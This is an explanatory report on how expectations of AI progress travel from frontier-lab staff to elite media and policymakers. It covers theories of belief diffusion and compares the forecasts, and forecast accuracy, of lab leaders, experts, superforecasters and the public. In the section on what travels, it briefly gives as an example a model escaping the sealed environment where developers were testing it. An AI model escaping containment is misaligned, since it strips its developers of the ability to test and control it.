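# How beliefs about AI progress spread from lab insiders to elite media and policymakers

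## Who are the insiders, and how can their beliefs reach the press and government?

Beliefs about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is improving tend to form first inside the companies that build it, because staff there see results before anyone else. They generally expect faster progress than journalists, officials or the public do. Some of their beliefs later appear in newspapers, on podcasts and in legislative hearings, often in altered form. People may come to treat a guess as fact, or dismiss a serious warning as marketing. Decades ago, sociologists and media scholars studying elections, missiles and toxic waste developed most of the useful ideas about how beliefs spread in this way.

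### The people

An insider is someone who works at a frontier lab (a company developing the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind) or who has regular access to a lab's unpublished results. Insiders hold quite different positions. A chief executive sees results from the whole company but also has to raise money. A researcher may know one project well and little about the others, and staff in sales or policy hear a lot second-hand. A claim from "people at OpenAI" is therefore hard to weigh without knowing their roles.

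Outsiders are everyone who must judge from published evidence, including most academics, journalists and officials, and the public. They also include superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions. The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys superforecasters, AI experts and the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

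Elite media are the outlets that officials, executives and other journalists follow, such as the *New York Times*, Axios, the *Economist* and a few podcasts. Policymakers are the legislators, ministers, civil servants and advisers who write rules and budgets, or block them. Both groups depend on insiders to an unusual degree. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, a close reading of two essays by lab chiefs, argues that journalists, critics and regulators could contest what earlier computing executives said about the future, whereas today almost nobody outside a few firms can see what the newest systems do. (Barkett's method covers how the essays persuade, and leaves open whether readers believed them.)

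People often move between these groups. Jack Clark was a technology reporter at Bloomberg before joining OpenAI and then co-founding Anthropic. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. David Sacks, an investor and co-host of the podcast *All-In*, became the White House adviser on AI in 2025. Later that year, Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, took advisory posts at Microsoft and Anthropic. Some civil servants are also insiders, because they test models before release at the UK's AI Security Institute.

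Beliefs probably spread into the labs as well as out of them. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, combined 57 interviews with AI professionals, a wider group than lab staff, with text from millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They found that the professionals' difficulties included keeping up with new information and explaining AI to colleagues, friends and family. To cope, the professionals drew on ready-made pictures of AI, such as a mere tool or a humanlike mind. Anthis and colleagues think these pictures circulate among experts, the press and the public.

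### What travels

Insiders can pass four different things to the press and government, and much confusion comes from failing to distinguish them. The first is a result, an event that somebody could in principle check, such as a model reaching a certain score or escaping the sealed environment where its developers were testing it. The second is an interpretation, a view of what a result amounts to. For example, a July 2026 headline in The Information (2026) reported an OpenAI researcher's opinion that the model GPT-5.6 is better at AI research than most human interns. That may well be right, but to check it a reader would need to know which interns the model was compared with, on what work, and over how long.

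Insiders express both forecasts and views about what should be done. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, a *Fortune* article (Lichtenberg, 2026), reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, puts the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

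A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the next. A senator could agree that a model escaped its test environment, blame a careless set-up, expect very rapid progress anyway, and still oppose a pause. But a reporter or official often hears all the claims in a single sentence, from a source who knows what the model did but has no special knowledge of what Congress should do about it. Combining the claims can also mislead people who dislike the policy into dismissing the result.

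### The vocabulary of progress

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Definitions vary, and the differences can move a forecast by years. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is a test of economic output. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI", and his criteria include being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

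A timeline is a forecast of when a stated capability will arrive. When a researcher has "a 2030 timeline for AGI", this usually means a 50% chance by that year, so the same researcher may think it quite likely that AGI will arrive much later. Timelines also change. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the *New York Times* when he left Google in 2023 that he had once thought general AI was decades away but now expected it sooner.

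A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI models. A score of 70% means that a model got 70% of those tasks right, but it doesn't directly measure how much of a job the model could do.

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Suppose a model completes half of the programming tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and 80% of those that take 25 minutes. Its 50% time horizon is two hours and its 80% time horizon is 25 minutes. Both figures measure the person's time, and the model itself may take a few minutes. A headline that gives the two-hour figure without the success rate makes the model sound more reliable than it is.

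### Five ideas about how beliefs spread

The two-step flow hypothesis came out of research on the 1940 US presidential election, in which Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues at Columbia University were surprised to find that other people swayed voters more than the mass media did. They proposed, as Elihu Katz quoted in *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957), that "ideas often flow from radio and print to opinion leaders" and from them to less active people. Katz judged that later studies had largely confirmed the hypothesis and refined it, for example by finding that opinion leaders themselves take their views mostly from other people, so that there are more than two steps. The sociologist Todd Gitlin had called opinion leaders mere conduits for the media, but Katz replied in *Communications Research Since Lazarsfeld* (1987) that they select and interpret. Applied to AI, the hypothesis implies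 that few officials read a lab's technical report and many hear about it from an adviser, a newsletter writer or a podcast host. If Katz is right, these go-betweens change the belief as they pass it on, so it matters a good deal who they are.

Agenda-setting theory holds that news coverage influences which issues people consider important. During the 1968 campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what most concerned them, and found that the voters' priorities matched those of the news media. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) reviews three decades of follow-up work and calls the evidence mixed but on the whole supportive, especially for issues most people don't experience directly, such as foreign policy. McCombs and Shaw were, however, assessing their own theory. Public concern can grow even as a problem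 shrinks. Between 1992 and 1994, the share of Texans who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2% to more than a third while recorded crime was falling, and the rise tracked newspaper coverage. Heavy coverage of AI would probably make the subject seem important without persuading people that AGI is near. The effect should also be stronger for superintelligence, which nobody has experienced, than for a local data centre.

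In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), Bennett proposed that leading news organisations "index" the range of views they present to the range voiced in mainstream government debate. Other voices appear mainly when they agree with something officials are already saying, or as protesters and lawbreakers. Bennett used four years of *New York Times* coverage of US funding for the Nicaraguan contras as a test case, and also recalled NBC news anchor Tom Brokaw asking what the media should have done about El Salvador once Congress fell silent. The hypothesis covers everyday news in prestige outlets, and Bennett allowed that the pattern loosens when official opinion is in disarray. On this view, warnings about superintelligence would stay at the margins of the news until prominent politicians took them up, and coverage would widen once those politicians disagreed.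 The hypothesis may need extending for AI, because where officials know little, reporters could index to the labs instead. The range of respectable opinion would then be whatever company leaders dispute among themselves.

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) defines an availability cascade as a self-reinforcing process in which a belief gains plausibility because people keep hearing it. It spreads because people who know little about a subject reasonably rely on what others seem to believe, and because people who care about their reputation repeat, or at least don't contradict, what looks like the accepted view. "Availability entrepreneurs" try to start cascades, for selfish or unselfish reasons. Kuran and Sunstein add that a cascade can do good by mobilizing people against a neglected problem, and that it can stay within one area or one circle of activists.

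The theory implies that belief in imminent AGI could surge without new evidence, and so could belief that progress has stalled. Insiders with good private information should be less prone than outsiders to copying others' beliefs, but they also have colleagues and reputations to consider, and a lab is a likely place for a local cascade. Lichtenberg applies the theory to resignations. A post by Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about the race to superintelligence, passed 100 million views within days, while a nearly identical one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg notes that the larger audience is not evidence that Coxon's claim is more credible.

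The "certainty trough" comes from MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy*, a sociological history of nuclear missile guidance. It describes how doubt about a technology varies with people's distance from its making. The makers are unsure because they know what goes wrong in the laboratory. Committed users, one step away, are the most confident, and doubt rises again among outsiders and backers of rival technologies. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, found much the same pattern among people involved in transplanting animal organs into humans, except that scientists looking for investment speak with great certainty about work they privately doubt. If AI follows this pattern, researchers would hedge, customers and investors would not, and lab leaders would sound more certain in public than in private.

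The trough describes how sure people are, not how fast they expect progress to be. A researcher can think AGI is likely within five years but be unsure of that estimate. Being close to the research also does not guarantee good judgement. Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers and found that they were sometimes worse than some users at spotting the shortcomings of their own models. Lahsen also found that makers and users were hard to tell apart. The same is true at AI labs, where the people who build the models also work with them every day.

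### Main episodes, February 2019 to December 2026

| Date | Episode |
|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2, a text-generating model, and withholds the full version |
| June 2022 | Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, tells the *Washington Post* that the company's LaMDA chatbot is sentient |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models |
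| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google in order to speak freely about AI risk |
| May 2023 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testifies before a US Senate subcommittee |
| May 2023 | Lab leaders and academics sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI |
| November 2023 | The UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI |
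| June 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, publishes the essay series *Situational Awareness* |
| September 2024 | Altman publishes the essay *The Intelligence Age* |
| October 2024 | Amodei publishes the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* |
| March 2025 | Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* releases the podcast episode "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming" |
| March 2025 | METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes its first time-horizon estimates |
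| April 2025 | The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes the scenario *AI 2027* |
| May 2025 | Amodei tells Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma resigns from Anthropic's safeguards team |
| July 2026 | More than 1,100 AI company employees sign an open letter on pacing AI development |
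| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| December 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI announce that unreleased models have found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet |

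## How far do insiders and outsiders differ about AI progress?

Surveys since 2025 show a large gap between the forecasts of frontier lab chiefs and those of almost everyone else. The forecasts of economists, policy researchers, AI company staff, superforecasters and the public overlap heavily, and on a few questions the public expects faster progress than the experts do. The views of researchers inside the frontier labs are less clear because few of them answer surveys.

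### The forecasts of five groups

Much of the evidence comes from LEAP, a panel that started in June 2025 and that the Forecasting Research Institute plans to survey monthly for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts as the kind of people policymakers would consult: much-cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies, and policy researchers. Superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same questions. Most questions have rules for deciding the outcome, so the institute can later score the answers and pay accurate forecasters more.

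Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, ran a longer, one-off survey between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final expert sample had 69 economists, 27 research and engineering staff from AI companies, and 25 AI policy researchers, and they also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average. Among other things, participants divided 100% between three descriptions of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

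- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It shrinks years of research into months or days, and writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.

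A capability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person can today. The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anybody has put it to use.

| Group | People | Slow (average) | Moderate (average) | Rapid (average) | Rapid (middle half of answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | 6.7–20% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 52 | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% | 5–20% |
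| Superforecasters | 38 | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% | 5–15% |
| Public | 401 | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% | 5–25% |

The groups' average probabilities for rapid progress lie within 5.5 percentage points of each other, with the public's the highest. Among company staff and policy researchers alone, the middle half of the answers spans 15 points, so a person's group is a rather weak predictor of their forecast.

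In most of their analyses, Karger and colleagues merge company staff with policy researchers as "AI experts", so the 16.1% in the table is not a figure for company staff alone. If the staff had averaged 25% and the policy researchers 7%, the merged figure would still have been about 16%.

In LEAP, Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, which were rarely statistically significant. Experts and the public differed more. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, experts expected a score of 75% by 2030 and the public expected 50%. But the two groups' forecasts still overlapped a good deal. Across the questions about AI progress, a randomly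 chosen expert was only 16% more likely than chance to predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public.

Experts can also disagree widely among themselves. A quarter of them thought drugs discovered with AI would bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter put the share below 10%. A newspaper could accurately quote only experts who expect a revolution, or only experts who expect very little.

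### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about the economy

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's effect on growth mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance in their participants' forecasts. Write *Y* for economic growth, *R* for whether progress turns out to be rapid, and *I* for a forecaster picked at random. Then

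Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *R*, *I*)] + E[Var(E[*Y* | *R*, *I*] | *R*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *R*])

The first term is each forecaster's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario, the second is disagreement between forecasters about growth in the same scenario, and the third is the difference that the scenario itself makes. For economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, the shares were 78.7%, 16.1% and about 5%. Only 0.3 percentage points of that last 5% came from economists giving different odds on rapid progress. On these numbers, disagreement about how AI would affect growth contributes roughly fifty times as much as disagreement about the odds of rapid progress.

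That ratio probably overstates how much of the disagreement is about economics. Karger and colleagues had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios, so two economists who disagree about whether AI will remain an assistant or become a strong collaborator count as disagreeing about economics. They also acknowledge that two people can both say "rapid" while imagining different AI capabilities. Still, other answers also suggest a disagreement about economics. When asked to suppose that AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expected annual growth of 3.5% around 2050, while company staff and policy researchers expected 5.3%. Economists explained their caution by citing electrification, cars and personal computers, which all took decades to show up in productivity figures.

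An economist who predicts ordinary growth may well agree with a lab researcher about what AI will be able to do. A reporter who presents that economist as a sceptic about AI progress has misunderstood the disagreement.

### What "AGI by 2050" means

The Forecasting Research Institute asked directly about AGI in the eighth wave of LEAP, held between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a headline median forecast of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters.

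The 2050 figure is conditional. Panellists first estimated the probability that, at some point before 2100, most LEAP panellists will agree that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. They then gave a date *assuming that this happens*, and the median date was 2050. Together, these answers give roughly a 40% chance of agreed AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 50%), and the chance would reach 50% only in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers, but reading the result as "experts think AGI is more likely than not by 2050" puts the date several years too early.

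The definition of AGI is also demanding. The system must be on sale and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the same post instead defines AGI as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work. A lab leader using a looser definition could truthfully announce AGI while most LEAP panellists, using this one, truthfully denied it.

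Respondents expected a narrower milestone much sooner. The institute asked when a model would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours on software tasks. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028, and the median member of the public 2037. The public expected the slowest progress here but was the most open to rapid progress in Karger and colleagues' survey, so it does not consistently expect slower progress than the other groups.

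The panel's own answers also vary with the question. In February 2026 LEAP ran a shortened version of Karger and colleagues' survey, and the median expert gave a 20% probability to the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Two months later the panel's answers about AGI implied a probability of about 20% by 2039, even though AGI as defined requires no physical ability. The two results can be partly reconciled, because the rapid scenario only has to be the best match among three descriptions, while AGI has to meet every clause of a strict definition. Still, someone looking for a number to quote could choose either 20% by 2030 or 20% by 2039.

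An even larger example comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), a survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When the question was instead about all human occupations becoming fully automatable, the 50% date was 2116. It is hard to see why machines that could do every task better would need another 69 years before they could do every job, so the difference presumably comes from how people respond to the two phrases. That 69-year difference is larger than any gap between insiders and outsiders in this section. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before, which suggests that these forecasts can change quickly as well as vary with wording.

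### The dispute over the 23% figure

LEAP's best-known early result also had a wording problem. In the first wave, in summer 2025, the institute asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. In the original version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues reported this as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and contrasted it with lab leaders' predictions of human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029.

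The pseudonymous blogger titotal objected in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that a forecast of how many people will say something is different from a probability that it is true. An expert might give rapid progress a 10% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to say "rapid" if it happens and 15% to say so if it doesn't. That expert should answer 22.5% (0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%). An expert who gives rapid progress a 40% chance, but expects only 50% of the panel to say "rapid" if it happens and 5% if it doesn't, should answer 23%. Their answers to LEAP's question are almost the same, even though the second expert thinks rapid progress is four times as likely.

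Many panellists probably ignored all this and gave their own probability. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, admitted misreading it. The institute's footnote described yet another question, about the chance that panellists would choose the rapid scenario. As titotal says, nobody can be sure which question people were answering.

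The institute corrected its paper and made the same correction to its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, defended the design on the grounds that nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" without an agreed judge, and that the panel is a reasonable one. Karger also argued that the paper's five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence, so one question makes little difference to them. That seems right, and titotal agrees that the criticism does not invalidate the report. But the question was the survey's closest to "will the lab leaders turn out to be right?", and its result was the figure outsiders were most likely to repeat. Copies of the paper with the old wording still circulate.

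Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mistake, also pointed out that panellists who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no option to choose. Even that scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes, which Bouchard thinks very unlikely by 2030. The missing option could push all the answers towards faster progress. The objection has some force for robots but much less for software. By May 2026, METR had measured an 80% horizon of just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

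Summaries can lose detail without containing an outright error. After the institute published LEAP's fifth wave in February 2026, Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that "bullish" was the wrong word for superforecasters' views on when AI would beat their benchmark. It also said the full report was more nuanced than the blog post. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in how soon people think AI will replace superforecasters.

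### Lab leaders and their staff

The leaders' forecasts look much earlier than anybody else's, but some of the difference comes from comparing what leaders say could happen with other people's median forecasts. In September 2024 Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", though it might take longer. The following month Dario Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, but could also take much longer. Someone can believe that it could happen by 2026 and still have a median forecast of 2035. Most LEAP experts could probably agree that AI might surpass people at most tasks by 2030, since the median expert gave this a 20% chance.

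That explanation does not cover everything leaders have said. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, citing Amodei's essay but leaving out the caveat. If expecting something means thinking it more likely than not, Anthropic was well ahead of nearly the whole LEAP panel.

Comparisons can also fail because the leader and the panel are talking about different events. Altman has predicted ten-person companies worth a billion dollars "pretty soon". In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, which covers LEAP's fourth wave, this appears beside the panel's forecasts for three companies with at most five employees each and valuations of at least $10 billion. The median expert expected that by the end of 2032. That is a much harder target, with half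 the staff and ten times the value, so the two forecasts could both be right. (The public expected it a year before the experts did, and superforecasters a year after.)

The available surveys cover the AI industry in general, so they cannot show whether the labs' own researchers agree with their chief executives. According to Karger and colleagues, 76 industry experts completed LEAP's first three waves. Of these, 20 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and another 21 worked at other leading AI companies or had contributed to major models. In the February 2026 wave, the median industry or policy expert gave rapid progress a 23% probability, compared with 20% for economists and 15% for computer scientists. People close to the industry seem to expect somewhat faster progress than academics, but most of them are far from expecting powerful AI within a year or two.

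So the large gap appears to be between lab leaders and everyone else, including much of the AI industry. The evidence is too weak to say whether this holds for the research staff of Anthropic or OpenAI. Twenty people from five companies are too few to represent any one lab, and those who agreed to take part may be unusual. Some staff, such as Evan Hubinger, clearly hold views as strong as their leaders', but people who speak publicly about the speed of AI progress are not a random sample either. An anonymous survey of everyone at a frontier lab would be much more informative.

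### Why insiders might expect more

The most respectable reason insiders differ from outsiders is that they have seen more evidence. METR used internal company data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but outsiders still have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot see, so a careful outsider could reasonably remain less convinced than an equally careful insider.

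Private evidence probably doesn't explain everything, though. If it did, we would expect outsiders without access to keep the same views until the labs published more, and industry experts to expect much more from AI than academics do. But superforecasters have changed their views quite a lot. In its first and eighth waves, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. Superforecasters thus closed about half of their distance from the experts in nine months. Most of them have no special access to the labs, so public evidence must have been enough to persuade them.

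Self-selection works in at least two ways. First, people who think AGI is near have more reason to join a frontier lab than people who think the idea absurd, so lab staff would expect faster progress than average even if the labs had no secrets. Second, few of the industry professionals invited to take the surveys do so. Karger and colleagues sent them about 2,200 invitations, including some duplicates, and 30 people completed the survey, compared with 38 of 54 superforecasters. LEAP had a slightly higher industry response rate, with 57 participants out of 1,640 people on its industry list, but policy researchers were about three times as likely to take part.

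It's hard to say which way this biases the results. Eight hours at $100 an hour may not appeal much to a lab researcher who thinks the next two years will decide everything, or to an engineer who thinks forecasting AGI is silly. Murphy and colleagues weight LEAP's answers to make the panel resemble the people they set out to reach, and report that this doesn't change the headline results. But weighting can only correct for recorded characteristics, and nobody recorded the beliefs of people who didn't reply. Karger and colleagues did not weight the company staff because there were too few.

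Critics usually point first to financial interest. Lab leaders raise money from investors who need to believe in rapid progress, which would fit the pattern Brown and Michael described, of scientists sounding more certain when looking for investment. But many company employees also hold shares, and their forecasts in LEAP are close to those of professors and superforecasters. If money were the main influence, employees' forecasts would probably differ more clearly. Leaders could still be an exception, since their public statements also serve as advertising to customers and recruits. That is a reason to discount their statements somewhat when they give no evidence, but it does not show that their forecasts are wrong.

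The surveys may bias forecasts towards ordinary outcomes. Karger and colleagues displayed historical data prominently beside their economic questions, and suggest that participants may have stuck too closely to it. They also acknowledge that their sample may have missed the people in industry with the most extreme expectations. Both problems would make outsiders and participating industry staff look more cautious than they are.

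### Expecting more is not the same as liking it

Surveys of whether people welcome AI don't measure how fast they think it will improve, though the press often cites them as evidence of that. Someone can expect superintelligence by 2030 and dread it, or expect very little progress and be content. In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked about 1,000 AI experts and 5,400 American adults about AI's effect on the country over the next 20 years. Of the experts, 56% said it would be positive, compared with 17% of the public, a far wider gap than any in the forecasts of progress. But as Murphy and colleagues point out, Pew asked for opinions, and its questions have no measurable outcome.

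When LEAP asked a similar question in its eighth wave, 57.5% of experts expected a positive effect, almost exactly Pew's figure for experts. But 42.0% of the public did too, compared with 17% in Pew's survey. This difference probably has more to do with who answered than with rising enthusiasm. People who take long, paid surveys about AI every few weeks are likely to be more interested in it than the average American, so LEAP's results may make the public seem closer to the experts than it is.

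A later wave suggests that the public is less likely than experts to expect AI to cause a disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave, from May and June 2026, which asked about the chance that AI causes an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70%, and the median member of the public at 35%. Members of the public are also less likely than experts to think AI will do the country good, so the simplest explanation is that they expect AI to matter less.

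## Whose forecasts have been closer to what happened?

Since 2022, people who expected fast progress in AI capabilities have mostly been closer to what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it somewhat less. Lab leaders seem to have slightly overestimated it, though their record is harder to score because they rarely answer the same questions as other forecasters. Cautious forecasts about economic growth and jobs have done well so far.

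### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

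| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

In July 2025 a Google DeepMind model solved five of the six problems at the Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians. It scored 35 points out of 42, the cutoff for gold.

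The usual way to grade such a forecast is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and somebody who always says 50% gets 0.25. On the Olympiad question the scores were:

- Experts: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.835
- Superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.955

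Both groups scored far worse than a coin toss would have, but so does anyone who gives a low probability to something that then happens, even a forecaster with perfect judgement. Events given an 8.6% chance should happen about one time in 12, and events given 2.3% about one time in 43. If no AI had reached gold by 2025, the scores would have been 0.007 and 0.001, and the superforecasters would have looked slightly better. One question therefore can't show that either estimate was unreasonable in 2022. The result is some evidence for the experts' estimate over the superforecasters', by the ratio of the two probabilities, nearly four to one, but other results could easily outweigh it.

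The other three AI results point the same way. Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters. These figures greatly overstate the evidence, because the four results are not independent. All four depended on AI models improving faster than people expected, so a forecaster who underestimated the pace of improvement would probably get all four wrong.

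Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups expected too much of climate technology, the experts more so. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected more than the superforecasters from both AI and climate technology but were right to do so only for AI, which is a reason to be a little wary of treating the AI results as proof that they had special insight. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that extends the current trend.

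### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed forecasts for 2025 that 421 people had made in a survey by the website AI Digest. Most were early in their careers and had some experience in AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. So they were mostly outsiders, but their expectations were closer to those of lab leaders than to the LEAP panel's.

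| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
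| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with errors in both directions. Some respondents had an advantage because OpenAI's o3 raised the best scores to 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench while the survey was under way. The revenue forecast was much too low, partly because the survey quoted an old figure for OpenAI. The true starting point was about $6.4 billion, but even a respondent who knew this and expected revenue to triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion.

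People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected them later. Epoch AI suggests this is because two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how much those scores have to do with AGI.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared a wider range of groups over 18 months. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is a member of the LEAP panel, had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and that mostly only company leaders were too optimistic, "and only a little". As a rule of thumb, he says that what leaders predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

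FrontierMath shows the size of the misses:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents, median | 40% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| Todd, August 2025 | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LEAP experts, median | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LEAP public, median | 50% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, but by the end of 2025, results had already exceeded Todd's forecast for the end of 2026. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the previous year's faster progress would last, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%. Forecasts that assume a score will keep rising by the same number of points therefore soon become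 too low.

Other forecasts also underestimated the speed of AI progress. Most forecasters expected the 80% time horizon on software tasks to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but they had passed $100 billion by July.

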